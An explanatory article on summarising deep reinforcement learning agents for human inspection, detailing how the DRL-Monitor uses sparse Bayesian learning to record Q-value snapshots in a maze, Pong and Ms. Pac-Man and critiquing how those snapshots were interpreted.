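# Monitoring and explaining deep reinforcement learning agents through selected behaviour snapshots

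## Why people inspect selected moments of an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that lead to higher total scores. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Nobody writes down the rules the agent follows, so people who have to approve it or work beside it learn what it does mostly by watching, and they don't have time to watch everything. Several research groups have therefore built methods that select a few moments for a person to inspect. These moments are called snapshots, and each usually consists of a screen image and the action the agent took.

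### The basic terms, in a game of Ms. Pac-Man

The arcade game Ms. Pac-Man is a good example, partly because several of the studies use it. The goal is to collect all the pellets and avoid the ghosts (Farama Foundation, *Ms PacMan*). *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording* (Dao, Mishra and Lee, 2018) uses the Atari version, where the player has three lives and loses one when caught by a ghost. Each dot is worth 10 points, and the player has nine possible actions (eight directions and standing still). *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a version where the player has at most four moves to choose from. It gives 10 points for a dot, 50 for a power pellet, and 200 for each ghost eaten in the short period after a power pellet when ghosts are edible.

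An episode is one game, from the start to the loss of the last life. A trajectory is any stretch of consecutive states and actions within an episode, and a state is the situation in which the agent has to act. In Atari games, according to the Farama Foundation, the agent can receive the colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels that a human player sees, a grey version of it, or the 128 bytes of the console's memory. A single screen does not show everything, such as which way a ghost is moving, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) fed their network the last four frames at once in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

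The reward is the change in score after an action. The agent tries to maximise not the next reward but the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a 10-point dot a hundred steps away is worth about 3.7 points now.

A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The state value is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from that state onward. Suppose the player stands at a junction with a ghost close by on the left and a row of dots on the right. Going right has a much higher Q-value than going left. In an empty corridor with no ghost nearby,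 the Q-values of the two directions are almost equal, because a wrong step wastes little more than a moment. Methods that rank states by importance start from the difference in Q-values between the actions available in a state.

### What the agent's network computes

The deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013 takes stacked frames as input and estimates a Q-value for each available action in a single pass. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves that keep it exploring. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

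This training uses a replay buffer, which stores past steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Drawing steps from it at random breaks up long runs of near-identical frames that would otherwise disrupt learning. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and noted that their buffer did not distinguish important steps from the rest. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replaced uniform sampling with prioritised sampling and did better on 41 of 49 Atari games. However, its priorities are meant to help the network learn, and the steps it favours may not help a person understand the trained agent.

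Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy directly. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a network to play Atari games. The network gives a probability for each action, and training also fits an estimate of the state value. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than that estimate predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. PPO limits how far one round of training can change the policy. With the usual setting of 0.2, the objective offers no further gain once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one 0.8 times as likely. PPO is still in use, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes it as the starting point for its own method.

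A method that selects moments by comparing Q-values can run directly on a deep Q-network, which estimates a value for every action in each state. It needs extra work to run on a PPO agent, which outputs action probabilities and a single value for the state.

Both kinds of network turn the image into a shorter list of numbers before the last step. Dao and colleagues use the term "perception" for the list their network produces just before it estimates Q-values. Two screens that differ in thousands of pixels can have nearly the same perception if the network treats them as the same situation. Some methods compare perceptions to check whether two snapshots are alike.

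### Why the score and the footage are not enough

Developers usually compare agents by average score, but the ranking can depend on which average they use. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. Over all of training, PPO had the highest average reward in 30 games and ACER in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest average in 28 games and PPO in 19.

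An average score also does not show where the points came from. One ghost at 200 points equals twenty dots, so an agent that hunts ghosts and an agent that avoids them can post the same total while taking quite different risks. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes three Pac-Man agents, each trained for 5 million steps, that were deliberately given different preferences. One most prefers ordinary pills, one power pills and one blue (edible) ghosts. To tell them apart, a viewer needs to see what each does when a pill and a ghost are both within reach. Training choices can also create such differences unintentionally. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, to make seven games with different scoring easier to learn with one set of settings. Under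 that rule, a dot and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man would count the same.

Dao and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent stayed below human level, and its reward curve did not show why. Among the stored snapshots, they found images of the agent heading for food with a ghost nearby, and concluded that it put too much weight on eating. This is an untested interpretation of a few images, but it is specific enough to test.

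Watching everything would in principle reveal such habits, but this would take a long time. Mnih and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million frames, which at the console's 60 frames a second is at least 46 hours of play in one game. A recording of Ms. Pac-Man that long would show largely corridors and dots. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, a recording from which a viewer would learn almost nothing. People faced with long recordings give up early or stop paying attention, and may miss the few states that matter. Watching only the first ten minutes doesn't solve this, because those minutes aren't chosen for their importance. In Amir and Amir's user study, people picked the better of two Pac-Man agents more often after seeing selected clips than after seeing opening clips or random ones.

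Random clips show, on average, the situations an agent usually encounters, while clips chosen for importance may all show rare emergencies. A viewer who does not know this will think emergencies are more common than they are.

### From explaining a decision to summarising a strategy

Most earlier work on explaining agents dealt with single decisions. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) proposed instead to show people in advance how an agent is likely to behave across many situations. They had in mind people who may have to choose between two agents, work alongside one, decide how much autonomy to grant it, or approve its strategy.

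The clearest example in *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), the longer version of the proposal, comes from medicine. An explanation of one decision gives the reasons why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary shows which treatments the agent would assign to a range of patients. A doctor who disputes a prescription wants the explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to use the agent needs the summary. Researchers call the explanation local and the summary global.

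The 2019 paper also states the task formally. Given a simulator of the agent, choose a set of state-action pairs

$$T = \langle (s_1,a_1), \dots, (s_k,a_k) \rangle$$

where k is the number of moments a person has time to look at. Alternatively, find the smallest set that meets some guarantee, such as covering the range of states. Amir and Amir select short trajectories instead of single pairs, on the ground that one second of a car's driving reveals little without what came before and after.

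Choosing the moments is one of three parts of the framework. The second is representing states in terms a person uses. A search-and-rescue robot may act on raw sensor readings, while its operator thinks in terms of a map and the chance of a collapse. The third is an interface through which the operator can ask for more, such as the riskiest situations or those in which two robots would act differently. Amir and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the moments. The first is to use the agent's own values, together with coverage, frequency and disagreement between agents. The second is to look for the examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the policy. The third is to have people program their own agents for the same task, and to use the distinctions they draw as a guide to what people find important. All this was a research programme, and its list of what a good summary needs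 is largely hypothesis.

A single snapshot can serve as both a local and a global explanation, so the line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Two surveys with the main title *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* classify the snapshots of Dao and colleagues differently. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) place them among training experiences that influenced the agent, while Saulières (2026) places them among summaries of a policy. Both choices are reasonable, because the monitor stores moments from training and people then read them as a summary of what the agent has learned.

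The best measure of the field's size is Saulières's survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, which covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. It lists 29 works on policy summaries. Of these, 13 present sequences of states and actions, and 8 present critical states, meaning single states that strongly affect the agent's behaviour. Another 6 use SHAP, which scores how much each input feature contributes to the agent's choice, and 2 compare policies. One paper appears under both sequences and SHAP, so the list holds 28 different papers. Sequences are the largest group but not a majority, although Saulières writes that most of the works use them. By comparison, the survey lists 88 works that make the policy itself readable, for example as a decision tree.

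The 29 works exclude some methods that also single out moments. Saulières separately counts 6 works that compare what happened with what would have happened under other actions, and 4 that look for the steps in an episode that most affected its result. Since the survey's cut-off, *From Actions to Words* (2025) has turned to summaries in text, and *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) has extended summaries to groups of agents. In the latter's user studies, people performed better and took no longer to answer. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still describes the global explanation of policies as a less mature area.

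### The order of an inspection

Which moments are worth inspecting depends on the question the inspector wants to answer. Someone looking for an agent's weak spots wants to see dangerous situations, but these may be of little help in choosing between two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can act alike in the states that matter most in any game, such as when escaping a ghost, so their separate summaries look much the same. To choose between the agents, the inspector should look for states where they act differently.

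Inspectors also differ in what they can access. An outside inspector may have only video, while the developer can rerun the training. This difference often determines the choice of method before anyone considers which is best.

| Family of selection methods | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Random or evenly spaced clips | Video only |
| Coverage of different situations | Recorded states, and a measure of how alike two of them are |
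| Critical states, by strength of preference | Action probabilities or Q-values in recorded states |
| State importance | Q-values for all actions, with recorded episodes or a simulator |
| Disagreement between two agents | Both policies, run on the same states |
| Effect on the outcome, learned from records | Many recorded episodes with their final rewards |
| Effect on the outcome, by counterfactual rollout | The agent, and a simulator that can restart from a recorded state |
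| Sparse Bayesian snapshots | The training run, with its perceptions, actions and Q-values |

A counterfactual rollout restarts the game from a recorded state, forces a different action and lets the agent play on. An inspector who has a PPO agent and a simulator but no Q-values can use the same procedure to estimate them, by forcing each action many times and averaging the returns. With nine actions and a hundred repetitions of each, this takes 900 rollouts per state.

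The inspector then selects the moments and presents them with enough context to explain the action. A still image of Ms. Pac-Man beside a ghost is ambiguous unless the viewer knows whether the ghost is edible. The inspector judges the agent only after this step, and then approves it, rejects it or decides when a person should take over.

The last step, which is easy to skip, is to test the viewer's judgement. Amir and colleagues propose asking viewers what the agent will do in states they have not seen, or which of several agents will perform better, and checking whether their confident answers are correct. The selection also needs to be tested for fidelity, meaning whether the moments it marks as important really affect the agent's result. Milani and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can raise people's trust even when it has no basis in how the agent decides. An inspector who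 finds the snapshots convincing should still write down a prediction, run the agent in a situation the summary left out, and compare the two.

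## Recording snapshots during training with sparse Bayesian learning

Dao and colleagues' DRL-Monitor records snapshots while the agent is still training, whereas most selection methods start from a finished agent. Its snapshots therefore also show how the agent's estimates changed during training. DRL-Monitor fits a second, much simpler model to the agent's Q-values. This model predicts a moment's Q-value from how closely the moment resembles past ones, and the fitting procedure drops every past moment that is not needed for its predictions. The remaining moments become the snapshots.

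Sparse Bayesian learning therefore records a moment because the moment helps to reproduce the agent's Q-values. It may record moments when every action was about equally good, which a method based on the gap between Q-values would skip.

### Lee's snapshot memory

The approach goes back to *Sparse Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, 2017), a doctoral dissertation about forgetting. Neural networks adapt quickly to new data and can lose what they learned before. Lee wanted an agent that kept its most significant experiences. To select them systematically, Lee used the relevance vector machine, a statistical model that bases its predictions on a small subset of its training examples.

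Lee's agent collected a batch of steps, fitted the model to them and checked the error. If the error was below a threshold, the agent saved the examples that the model had retained in a "snapshot memory". It added these examples to the training data for the next batch so that a run of one-sided experience could not displace them. An earlier version, which processed each step as it arrived and had no snapshot memory, was unstable when learning harder tasks.

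One of Lee's test tasks was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Over ten runs, the agent kept an average of 11.5 examples. An agent built on support vector machines, an older method that also keeps a subset of examples, kept an average of 286. The medians were closer, at 10.5 and 128.5, because the older method kept very many examples in a few runs. Lee could also interpret the examples. Four of one trained agent's 12 examples were for pushing right, and these helped it choose that action once the car was far enough up the left slope. In a harder task, a simulated octopus arm with 30 muscle controls, the agent ended with 21 snapshots containing only two distinct actions. Lee warned that a memory this small could miss important samples and produce a poor policy.

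These tasks described each state with a few numbers, only two for mountain car (position and velocity). Even the simplest game that Dao and colleagues used, a maze, has screens of 80 by 80 pixels in three colours, or 19,200 numbers. They used a Double DQN to play the games and Lee's method to observe it. A Double DQN is a variant of the deep Q-network that uses one network to pick the best next action and another to value it.

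### How the monitor measures similarity

For each step in a batch, the monitor takes the perception p, the action a and the Q-value from the agent. It turns the action into a short vector so that distances can be measured between actions as well as between perceptions. In the maze, left is [−1, 0], right is [1, 0], up is [0, 1] and down is [0, −1].

The monitor compares two moments with a product of two kernels, one for the perceptions and one for the actions:

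$$k(x,x_i) = k_s(p,p_i)\times k_a(a,a_i)$$

Both are radial basis kernels. In Lee's notation such a kernel has the form

$$k(u,v)=\exp(-g\,\lVert u-v\rVert^2)$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number g sets how fast it falls. Because the two kernels multiply, moments count as similar only if both the situation and the action match. Suppose two screens have a perception similarity of 0.95, and g is 1 for actions. If the agent went left both times, the overall similarity is 0.95. If it went left once and up once, the similarity drops to about 0.13, and for left and right to about 0.02.

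The action vectors rest on the assumption that left is more like up than like right. This is reasonable in an open maze, but at a junction in Ms. Pac-Man with a ghost above and dots to the left, moving up and moving left have little in common.

Dao and colleagues do not include g for either kernel in their list of settings, so anyone who repeats the work will have to choose it. Lee used pilot tests to choose it and settled on 0.1 for mountain car, 1 for balancing a pole and 10 for the octopus arm.

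### The relevance vector machine

The monitor's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to past examples:

$$\hat Q(x)=\sum_i w_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

To write the fit for a whole batch of N examples, let φᵢ be the column of similarities between example i and every example in the batch, and let Φ be the matrix of these columns. The batch's Q-values are then

$$Q=\Phi w+\varepsilon$$

where ε is normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ².

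There is one weight per example, so an ordinary fit could match the batch perfectly and predict badly elsewhere. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, restrains the weights with a prior, a probability distribution that describes them before the data come in. Each weight is normally distributed around zero with its own precision αᵢ, which is the inverse of its variance:

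$$w_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha_i^{-1})$$

A small αᵢ lets the weight move far from zero, while an infinite αᵢ fixes it at zero, which removes the example from the model.

For given precisions, Bayes' rule yields a normal distribution for the weights after the data. Its covariance and mean are

$$\Sigma=(A+\sigma^{-2}\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1},\qquad \mu=\sigma^{-2}\,\Sigma\,\Phi^\top Q$$

where A is the diagonal matrix of the αᵢ. The monitor uses the means as weights, and the diagonal of Σ shows how uncertain each one is.

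What remains is to choose the precisions. Tipping picks the values that make the observed targets most probable once the weights have been averaged out. This probability, the marginal likelihood, has the logarithm

$$\mathcal L=-\tfrac12\left[N\log 2\pi+\log|C|+Q^\top C^{-1}Q\right],\qquad C=\sigma^2 I+\sum_m \alpha_m^{-1}\varphi_m\varphi_m^\top$$

The last term in the bracket shrinks when the model fits the actual Q-values well. The term log|C| grows with every example in the model, because a model with more examples spreads its probability over more possible sets of Q-values. An example raises the likelihood only if it reduces the last term by more than it increases log|C|.

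### The rule for adding and deleting examples

Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, showed that this trade-off has an exact solution for one example at a time. They separate example i from the rest of the covariance:

$$C=C_{-i}+\alpha_i^{-1}\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top$$

Taking an example out thus means subtracting the inverse of its precision times the outer product of its column. Two numbers then decide its fate:

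$$s_i=\varphi_i^\top C_{-i}^{-1}\varphi_i,\qquad q_i=\varphi_i^\top C_{-i}^{-1}Q$$

Faul and Tipping call s the sparsity factor and q the quality factor. The sparsity factor measures how much the example would inflate C. Lee writes the quality factor in a more intuitive form, as the sum of the errors that the model makes without the example, each weighted by its similarity to the example, divided by σ². A large q, positive or negative, means that the model is consistently wrong around this example.

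The part of the log likelihood that depends on αᵢ is

$$\ell(\alpha_i)=\tfrac12\left[\log\alpha_i-\log(\alpha_i+s_i)+\frac{q_i^2}{\alpha_i+s_i}\right]$$

and it has a single maximum:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{s_i^2}{q_i^2-s_i}\ \text{ if } q_i^2>s_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\infty\ \text{ otherwise}$$

This leads to three operations.

| | Example is in the model | Example is outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| q² > s | Re-estimate α | Add it, with the new α |
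| q² ≤ s | Delete it | Leave it out |

Tipping and Faul (2003), in *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models*, turned the rule into an algorithm that starts with almost no examples and adds and deletes them one by one. Each pass of the loop in Tipping's lecture slides, *Sparse Bayesian Models*, picks an example, compares q² with s, carries out the operation in the table, updates the noise variance if it is being estimated, and recomputes q and s for every example. The loop repeats until nothing changes. On a regression task with 1,000 training examples, the original method took 4 minutes 17 seconds and the fast one took 14 seconds. Tipping recommends the fast version for any implementation on his website, and engineers still work on it. *General Pruning Criteria for Fast SBL* (2025) describes it as coordinate ascent, meaning that it increases the marginal likelihood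 by adjusting one precision at a time.

Dao and colleagues set the noise variance at first to a tenth of the variance of the Q-values. Afterwards they re-estimate it from the remaining error:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\lVert Q-\hat Q\rVert^2}{N-M+\sum_m\alpha_m\Sigma_{mm}}$$

where M is the number of examples in the model.

Tipping's formulas are the safer ones to use when programming the monitor, since the later texts contain slips. Dao and colleagues write A as α times the identity matrix, as if all weights shared one precision, and give the marginal likelihood a mean of Φμ instead of zero. Lee's dissertation and Dao's *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both use α instead of its inverse in the formula for the covariance without example i.

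### A worked example with three frames

Take a batch of three frames with noise variance 1. Frames 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, and frame 3 resembles neither of them. The agent's Q-values are 10, 9 and −5. The columns of similarities are

$$\varphi_1=(1,\,0.9,\,0),\quad \varphi_2=(0.9,\,1,\,0),\quad \varphi_3=(0,\,0,\,1)$$

While the model is empty, C is the identity matrix. For frame 1, s is 1² + 0.9² = 1.81, and q is 1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 18.1. Since q² is far greater than s, the algorithm adds frame 1 to the model with a precision of about 0.010 and a weight of about 9.9.

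Frame 2 would have entered the model just as easily before frame 1 was added, when its s was 1.81 and its q was 18. But with frame 1 in the model, the prediction for frame 2 is 0.9 × 9.94, about 8.95, and the true value is 9. This leaves almost no error for frame 2 to correct, so the rule keeps it out. Frame 3 is different because the model still predicts 0 for it.

| Frame tested | s | q | q² | Result |
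|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 18.1 | 327.6 | Enters, weight about 9.9 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.010 | Stays out |
| 3 | 1 | −5 | 25 | Enters, weight about −4.8 |

The weights fall slightly short of 10 and −5 because the prior pulls them towards zero. Their standard deviations are about 0.7 and 1.0.

The value of s falls as an example's overlap with those already in the model rises, although Lee and Dao both describe s as a measure of that overlap. In the table, s for frame 2 drops from 1.81 to 0.030. A near-duplicate therefore has a low threshold to meet, but it usually fails because its q has dropped even further.

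Testing the frames in a different order can still give the same result. Suppose the algorithm starts with frame 2. The fitted weight for frame 2 is about 9.9, which is too high for that frame's value of 9 but predicts only about 8.9 for frame 1, whose value is 10. The algorithm therefore adds frame 1, whose q² of about 0.090 exceeds its s of about 0.030. When the algorithm tests frame 2 again, its q² of 0.022 is below its s of 0.035, so the rule deletes it. This leaves the same two frames as before.

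### Why so few examples survive

Long stretches of play consist of frames that resemble each other and have similar Q-values, so one frame can stand in for many, and the rule removes the rest completely. In Tipping's original method, the precisions of unneeded examples grew until they were numerically indistinguishable from infinity. Faul and Tipping proved that the maximum is exactly at infinity whenever q² is below s, so the weights of the removed examples are exactly zero and do not depend on a chosen cut-off for small weights.

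Deletion is a large part of how sparse Bayesian learning keeps its models small. Tipping's slides compare the algorithm with an add-only method on a test signal with 5,120 candidate components of two kinds. The Bayesian algorithm made 107 additions and 96 deletions and ended with 12 components, while the add-only method ended with 82.

The number of examples the model keeps depends heavily on the noise variance, σ². In *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression*, Ament and Gomes (2021) give a rule that compares a score for each candidate example with σ. The score measures how well the error left by the other examples lines up with the candidate's column of similarities, scaled by the part of that column that the others do not already cover. The candidate belongs in the model only if its score is greater than σ. In the three-frame batch, where σ is 1, the score is about 0.6 for frame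 2 and 5 for frame 3.

In the monitor, σ measures how much error the imitation may make rather than actual noise, because a trained network always gives the same Q-value for the same screen. Tipping's slides include an example of this use, in which the algorithm approximates a smooth curve produced by another model. It needed 7 of 100 candidates with σ at 0.1, 15 of 100 with σ at 0.001, and 20 of 2,000 with σ at 0.001. The number of snapshots therefore depends on the precision demanded of the monitor as well as the variety of the agent's behaviour, so two agents' snapshot counts are comparable only under the same settings.

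The kernel matters just as much. If g is very large, each frame resembles only itself, and the rule admits every frame whose Q-value exceeds σ in absolute value, so the record would be little more than a list of high and low values.

When two frames are practically identical, the mathematics does not favour either one. Tipping points out that two identical columns can share the weight in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction. In Dao's dissertation the fit begins from a single random example, so chance may decide which of the two frames is recorded, and it would be a mistake to read meaning into the choice.

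### From a fit to a stored snapshot

A fit that reproduces the Q-values badly would leave meaningless examples behind, so the monitor filters the fits before it stores anything. A fit passes if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat Q_i-Q_i)^2}\;<\;\tau\sqrt{\sum_i(\bar Q-Q_i)^2}$$

where Q̄ is the average Q-value in the batch. The right-hand side is τ times the error of a model that always predicts the average. Dao and colleagues set τ to 0.5 for the maze and 0.1 for Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. Squaring both sides shows how strict this is: the fit has to account for more than 75% of the variance in the maze and more than 99% in the two Atari games. The three-frame fit passes easily, with 0.21 on the left and 11.9 under the square root on the right.

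Lee's filter used a fixed error limit, which has to be adjusted to the size of the rewards. The relative limit carries over more easily from one game to another. Both filters test a fit on the data used to make it. Lee computes the error on the training samples, and Dao and colleagues likewise describe their filter as a check on whether the training succeeded. A fit could therefore pass by keeping many examples and still predict poorly on new screens.

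The filter can also leave gaps in the record, because a batch that fails contributes no snapshots. Batches may fail just when the agent meets something new and its Q-values are hardest to imitate. An inspector should check how many batches failed and when during training.

Examples from a successful fit then go to the storage, which keeps the raw image, the action, and the mean and variance of the weight. If the storage already holds the same snapshot, the monitor updates its weight:

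$$w_i^{\text{stored}}\leftarrow(1-c)\,w_i^{\text{stored}}+c\,w_i^{\text{new}}$$

Dao and colleagues set c to 1, which replaces the old weight entirely, so an inspector sees only the most recent weights at the end of training. Lee also used 1 for mountain car, but used 0.1 for the pole and 0.6 for the octopus arm, which let the weights change more gradually.

A new example that closely resembles a stored snapshot, with a similarity above 0.99, does not get an entry of its own. The monitor adds its weight to the stored snapshot's, scaled by the similarity:

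$$w_i^{\text{stored}}\leftarrow(1-c)\,w_i^{\text{stored}}+c\sum_j k(x_j,x_i)\,w_j^{\text{new}}$$

When c is 1, two new snapshots, one with weight 6 and similarity 0.995 and the other with weight 4 and similarity 0.992, give the stored snapshot a weight of about 9.9. The threshold is strict enough that frames 1 and 2 from the example, whose similarity is 0.9, would both have stayed in storage if the fit had kept them both. With a single radial basis kernel, a pair with similarity 0.9 is a little over three times as far apart as a pair with similarity 0.99.

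The monitor adds the stored snapshots to its next batch of training data, as Lee's agent did. Over time, the storage accumulates many snapshots that the current fit no longer uses, so Dao and colleagues display only the active ones, whose weights are not close to zero. An inactive snapshot can still be interesting as evidence of something that shaped the agent's estimates earlier in training.

### What the weights mean

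A positive weight raises the predicted Q-value of similar situations in which the agent takes a similar action, and a negative weight lowers it. Dao and colleagues draw the actions of positive snapshots in green and those of negative snapshots in red, so viewers may read them as good and bad moves. They also describe some negative snapshots in Pong as marking harmful moves. This reading can be correct in some cases, but the sign of the weight alone doesn't show whether a move was good or bad.

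A small change to the three frames shows why. If frame 2 had a Q-value of 4 instead of 9 and nothing else changed, the prediction from frame 1 alone would be far too high for frame 2, so frame 2 would enter the model as a correction. Once the precisions converged, the weights of frames 1 and 2 would be about 30 and −23. Frame 2 would then appear in red, although the agent expects a positive return from it.

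The same example casts doubt on ranking snapshots by the size of their weights, which is how Dao and colleagues choose the three "most effective" ones to show at each stage. Frames 1 and 2 would rank highest, with weights several times their Q-values, because the frames are similar and their weights offset each other. Frame 3, the only one with a negative Q-value, would rank last. Before drawing conclusions from a large weight, an inspector should check the snapshot's Q-value and whether a similar snapshot has a weight of the opposite sign.

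A snapshot's weight also depends on the model's baseline. Lee's model includes a constant term, but Dao and colleagues' formula does not, so its prediction falls to zero for any moment unlike all the snapshots. In a game where nearly every Q-value is positive, most isolated snapshots will therefore have positive weights, whether the agent played well or badly at those moments. A weight also doesn't show how an action compares with its alternatives. If a snapshot of Ms. Pac-Man moving left has a high positive weight, moving right could still have an even higher Q-value.

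Above all, the monitor models the agent's values but does not show how the network computes them. Lee's agent did use its snapshots to compute the Q-values on which it acted. The network that Dao and colleagues monitor has no stored examples to draw on, only its learned weights. Their paper describes the agent as remembering or reusing snapshots, but this description fits the monitor better than the network.

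Dao's dissertation classes the method as re-approximation, which means imitating a network with a model that people can read. It describes such methods as watching only the network's inputs and outputs, but DRL-Monitor also needs the perception, which comes from inside the network. Someone who can only send screens to an agent and receive actions back therefore cannot run it. The perceptions also change as the network trains, so the same screen produces different numbers a million steps later. Comparing an old snapshot with a new screen is meaningful only if both perceptions come from the same version of the network. The perceptions can be recomputed from the stored raw images.

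A monitor may approximate the Q-values closely and still mispredict the agent's choices. If the Q-values in a batch have a standard deviation of 100 and τ is 0.1, a fit can pass with a typical error of just under 10. The Q-values of going left and going right in an empty corridor may differ by 2, so the monitor's predictions could easily put them in the wrong order and the fit would still pass. A better check is to compute the network's Q-values and the monitor's predictions for every available action on screens from later episodes not used in the fit, and count how often the same action has the highest value in both.

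## What the sparse Bayesian snapshots showed, and how their number was cut

Dao and colleagues ran DRL-Monitor on a Double DQN agent in three games: a maze, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. At several points in training, they looked at the active snapshots alongside the agent's score. By the end of training, the monitor had stored 764 snapshots in Pong, 221 of them active, and 993 in Ms. Pac-Man, 236 of them active. At ten seconds each, reviewing Ms. Pac-Man's active snapshots would take about 40 minutes, and reviewing all 993 would take about two and three-quarter hours. In 2021 the group reduced these numbers, but the smaller models reproduced the agent's values less accurately.

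### How the snapshots changed during training

The maze is an 8 by 8 grid with obstacles. The agent loses 1 point for each move. If it bumps into an obstacle or the edge, it loses 5 points and stays where it was. It gains 30 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. There are at most 64 positions and four actions, so a person could print every Q-value on one page and check the snapshots against it.

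Some of the active snapshots had negative weights early and midway through training, but all had positive weights after training converged. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the replay buffer, which fills with successful steps as the agent gets better at reaching the goal. The reward scale would also make the weights positive. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that takes the shortest route can expect a positive return from up to about 27 moves away, and opposite corners of an empty 8 by 8 grid are only 14 moves apart. Even a poor move can have a high Q-value. An agent that bumps into a wall next to the goal loses 5 points but can still reach the goal on the next move, so the bump has a Q-value of about 25, compared with 30 for moving straight to the goal.

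The weights were highest along the usual path and near the goal. They were low on the right side of the maze, which the agent had rarely explored because it always started at the top left. A low weight can therefore mean that the agent has little experience of a place or that it expects little reward there.

In the two Atari games, Dao and colleagues selected the three snapshots with the largest weights, positive or negative, at three stages of training. The descriptions below follow their reading of the images.

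| Game | Training iterations | What the three snapshots show |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 300,000 | Moments that lead directly to a lost point |
| Pong | 1.5 million | Catching the ball when it is already close |
| Pong | 1.9 million | A harmful move, and how to move while the ball is still far away |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 300,000 | Standing still |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.2 million | Moving towards food |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2.4 million | Avoiding a ghost, and twice moving towards food with a ghost nearby |

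The Pong sequence makes sense and fits the agent's rising score. But Dao and colleagues knew which stage each image came from, and anyone would expect a Pong agent to lose points before it learns to return the ball. A fairer test would be to shuffle the images, hide their dates and ask someone else to put them in order. If that person ordered them no better than randomly chosen frames from the same stages, the selection would have added nothing.

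### Explaining one decision by similar snapshots

DRL-Monitor can also explain a single move. It compares the agent's perception of the current screen with every active snapshot and displays the three with the highest computed similarity, so the viewer can see what the agent did in those moments. In the maze, Dao and colleagues showed each snapshot's weight and similarity above its image.

Dao and colleagues tried this from two starting positions in the maze. From the usual start, the agent took the best path, and the snapshots retrieved at a junction showed the correct turn. From an unfamiliar start, it took a longer path than necessary. Dao and colleagues write that the retrieved snapshots show when the agent decided wrongly and what it did. But a viewer can see the better route through a maze without the snapshots. They would be more useful in a game where the right move is not obvious,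 and there the viewer would need another way to tell whether the recorded action was a mistake.

In Pong, the three snapshots retrieved at one point in a winning rally were nearly the same. In each, the agent hit the ball with the edge of its bar to send it past the opponent. This is good evidence that the agent repeats this shot, but a viewer learns little more about the move from three such similar snapshots than from one.

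The closest snapshot may also have little effect on the monitor's prediction, which is the sum of weight times similarity over all active snapshots. For example, a snapshot with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2 adds 1.8 to the predicted Q-value, while a more distant one with a similarity of 0.4 and a weight of 20 adds 8. A display should therefore give the product for each snapshot and the share of the whole prediction that the three account for, since that share may be small.

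Retrieval can also hide counterexamples. The kernel compares actions as well as perceptions, so a nearly identical screen on which the agent moved the other way drops out of the top three. Yet this is often the screen an inspector most wants to see, to find out why the agent acted differently. Comparing perceptions alone brings these screens back.

### The diagnosis of the Ms. Pac-Man agent

The most ambitious conclusion drawn from the snapshots was that the Ms. Pac-Man agent overvalued food. It rests on the two images from 2.4 million iterations in which the agent heads for food near a ghost. Both images have positive weights. Dao and colleagues called this bias "the key reason" for the agent's weak play and suggested that the replay buffer might contain too many positive rewards and too few negative ones.

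Two images are weak evidence for that conclusion. Both came from a ranking by weight size, which can favour snapshots that merely offset each other. They also cannot show how often the agent behaves this way or how many lives it loses as a result. Moving towards food near a ghost may even be right if the ghost is edible or the agent has time to escape.

The reward could explain the behaviour as well as the replay buffer could. Dao and colleagues do not mention a points penalty for losing a life. Without one, an agent that is caught loses only the points it would have collected later. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 10-point dot 300 steps away is worth about half a point now, so an agent could rationally risk a life for a nearby dot, even if the buffer were rebalanced.

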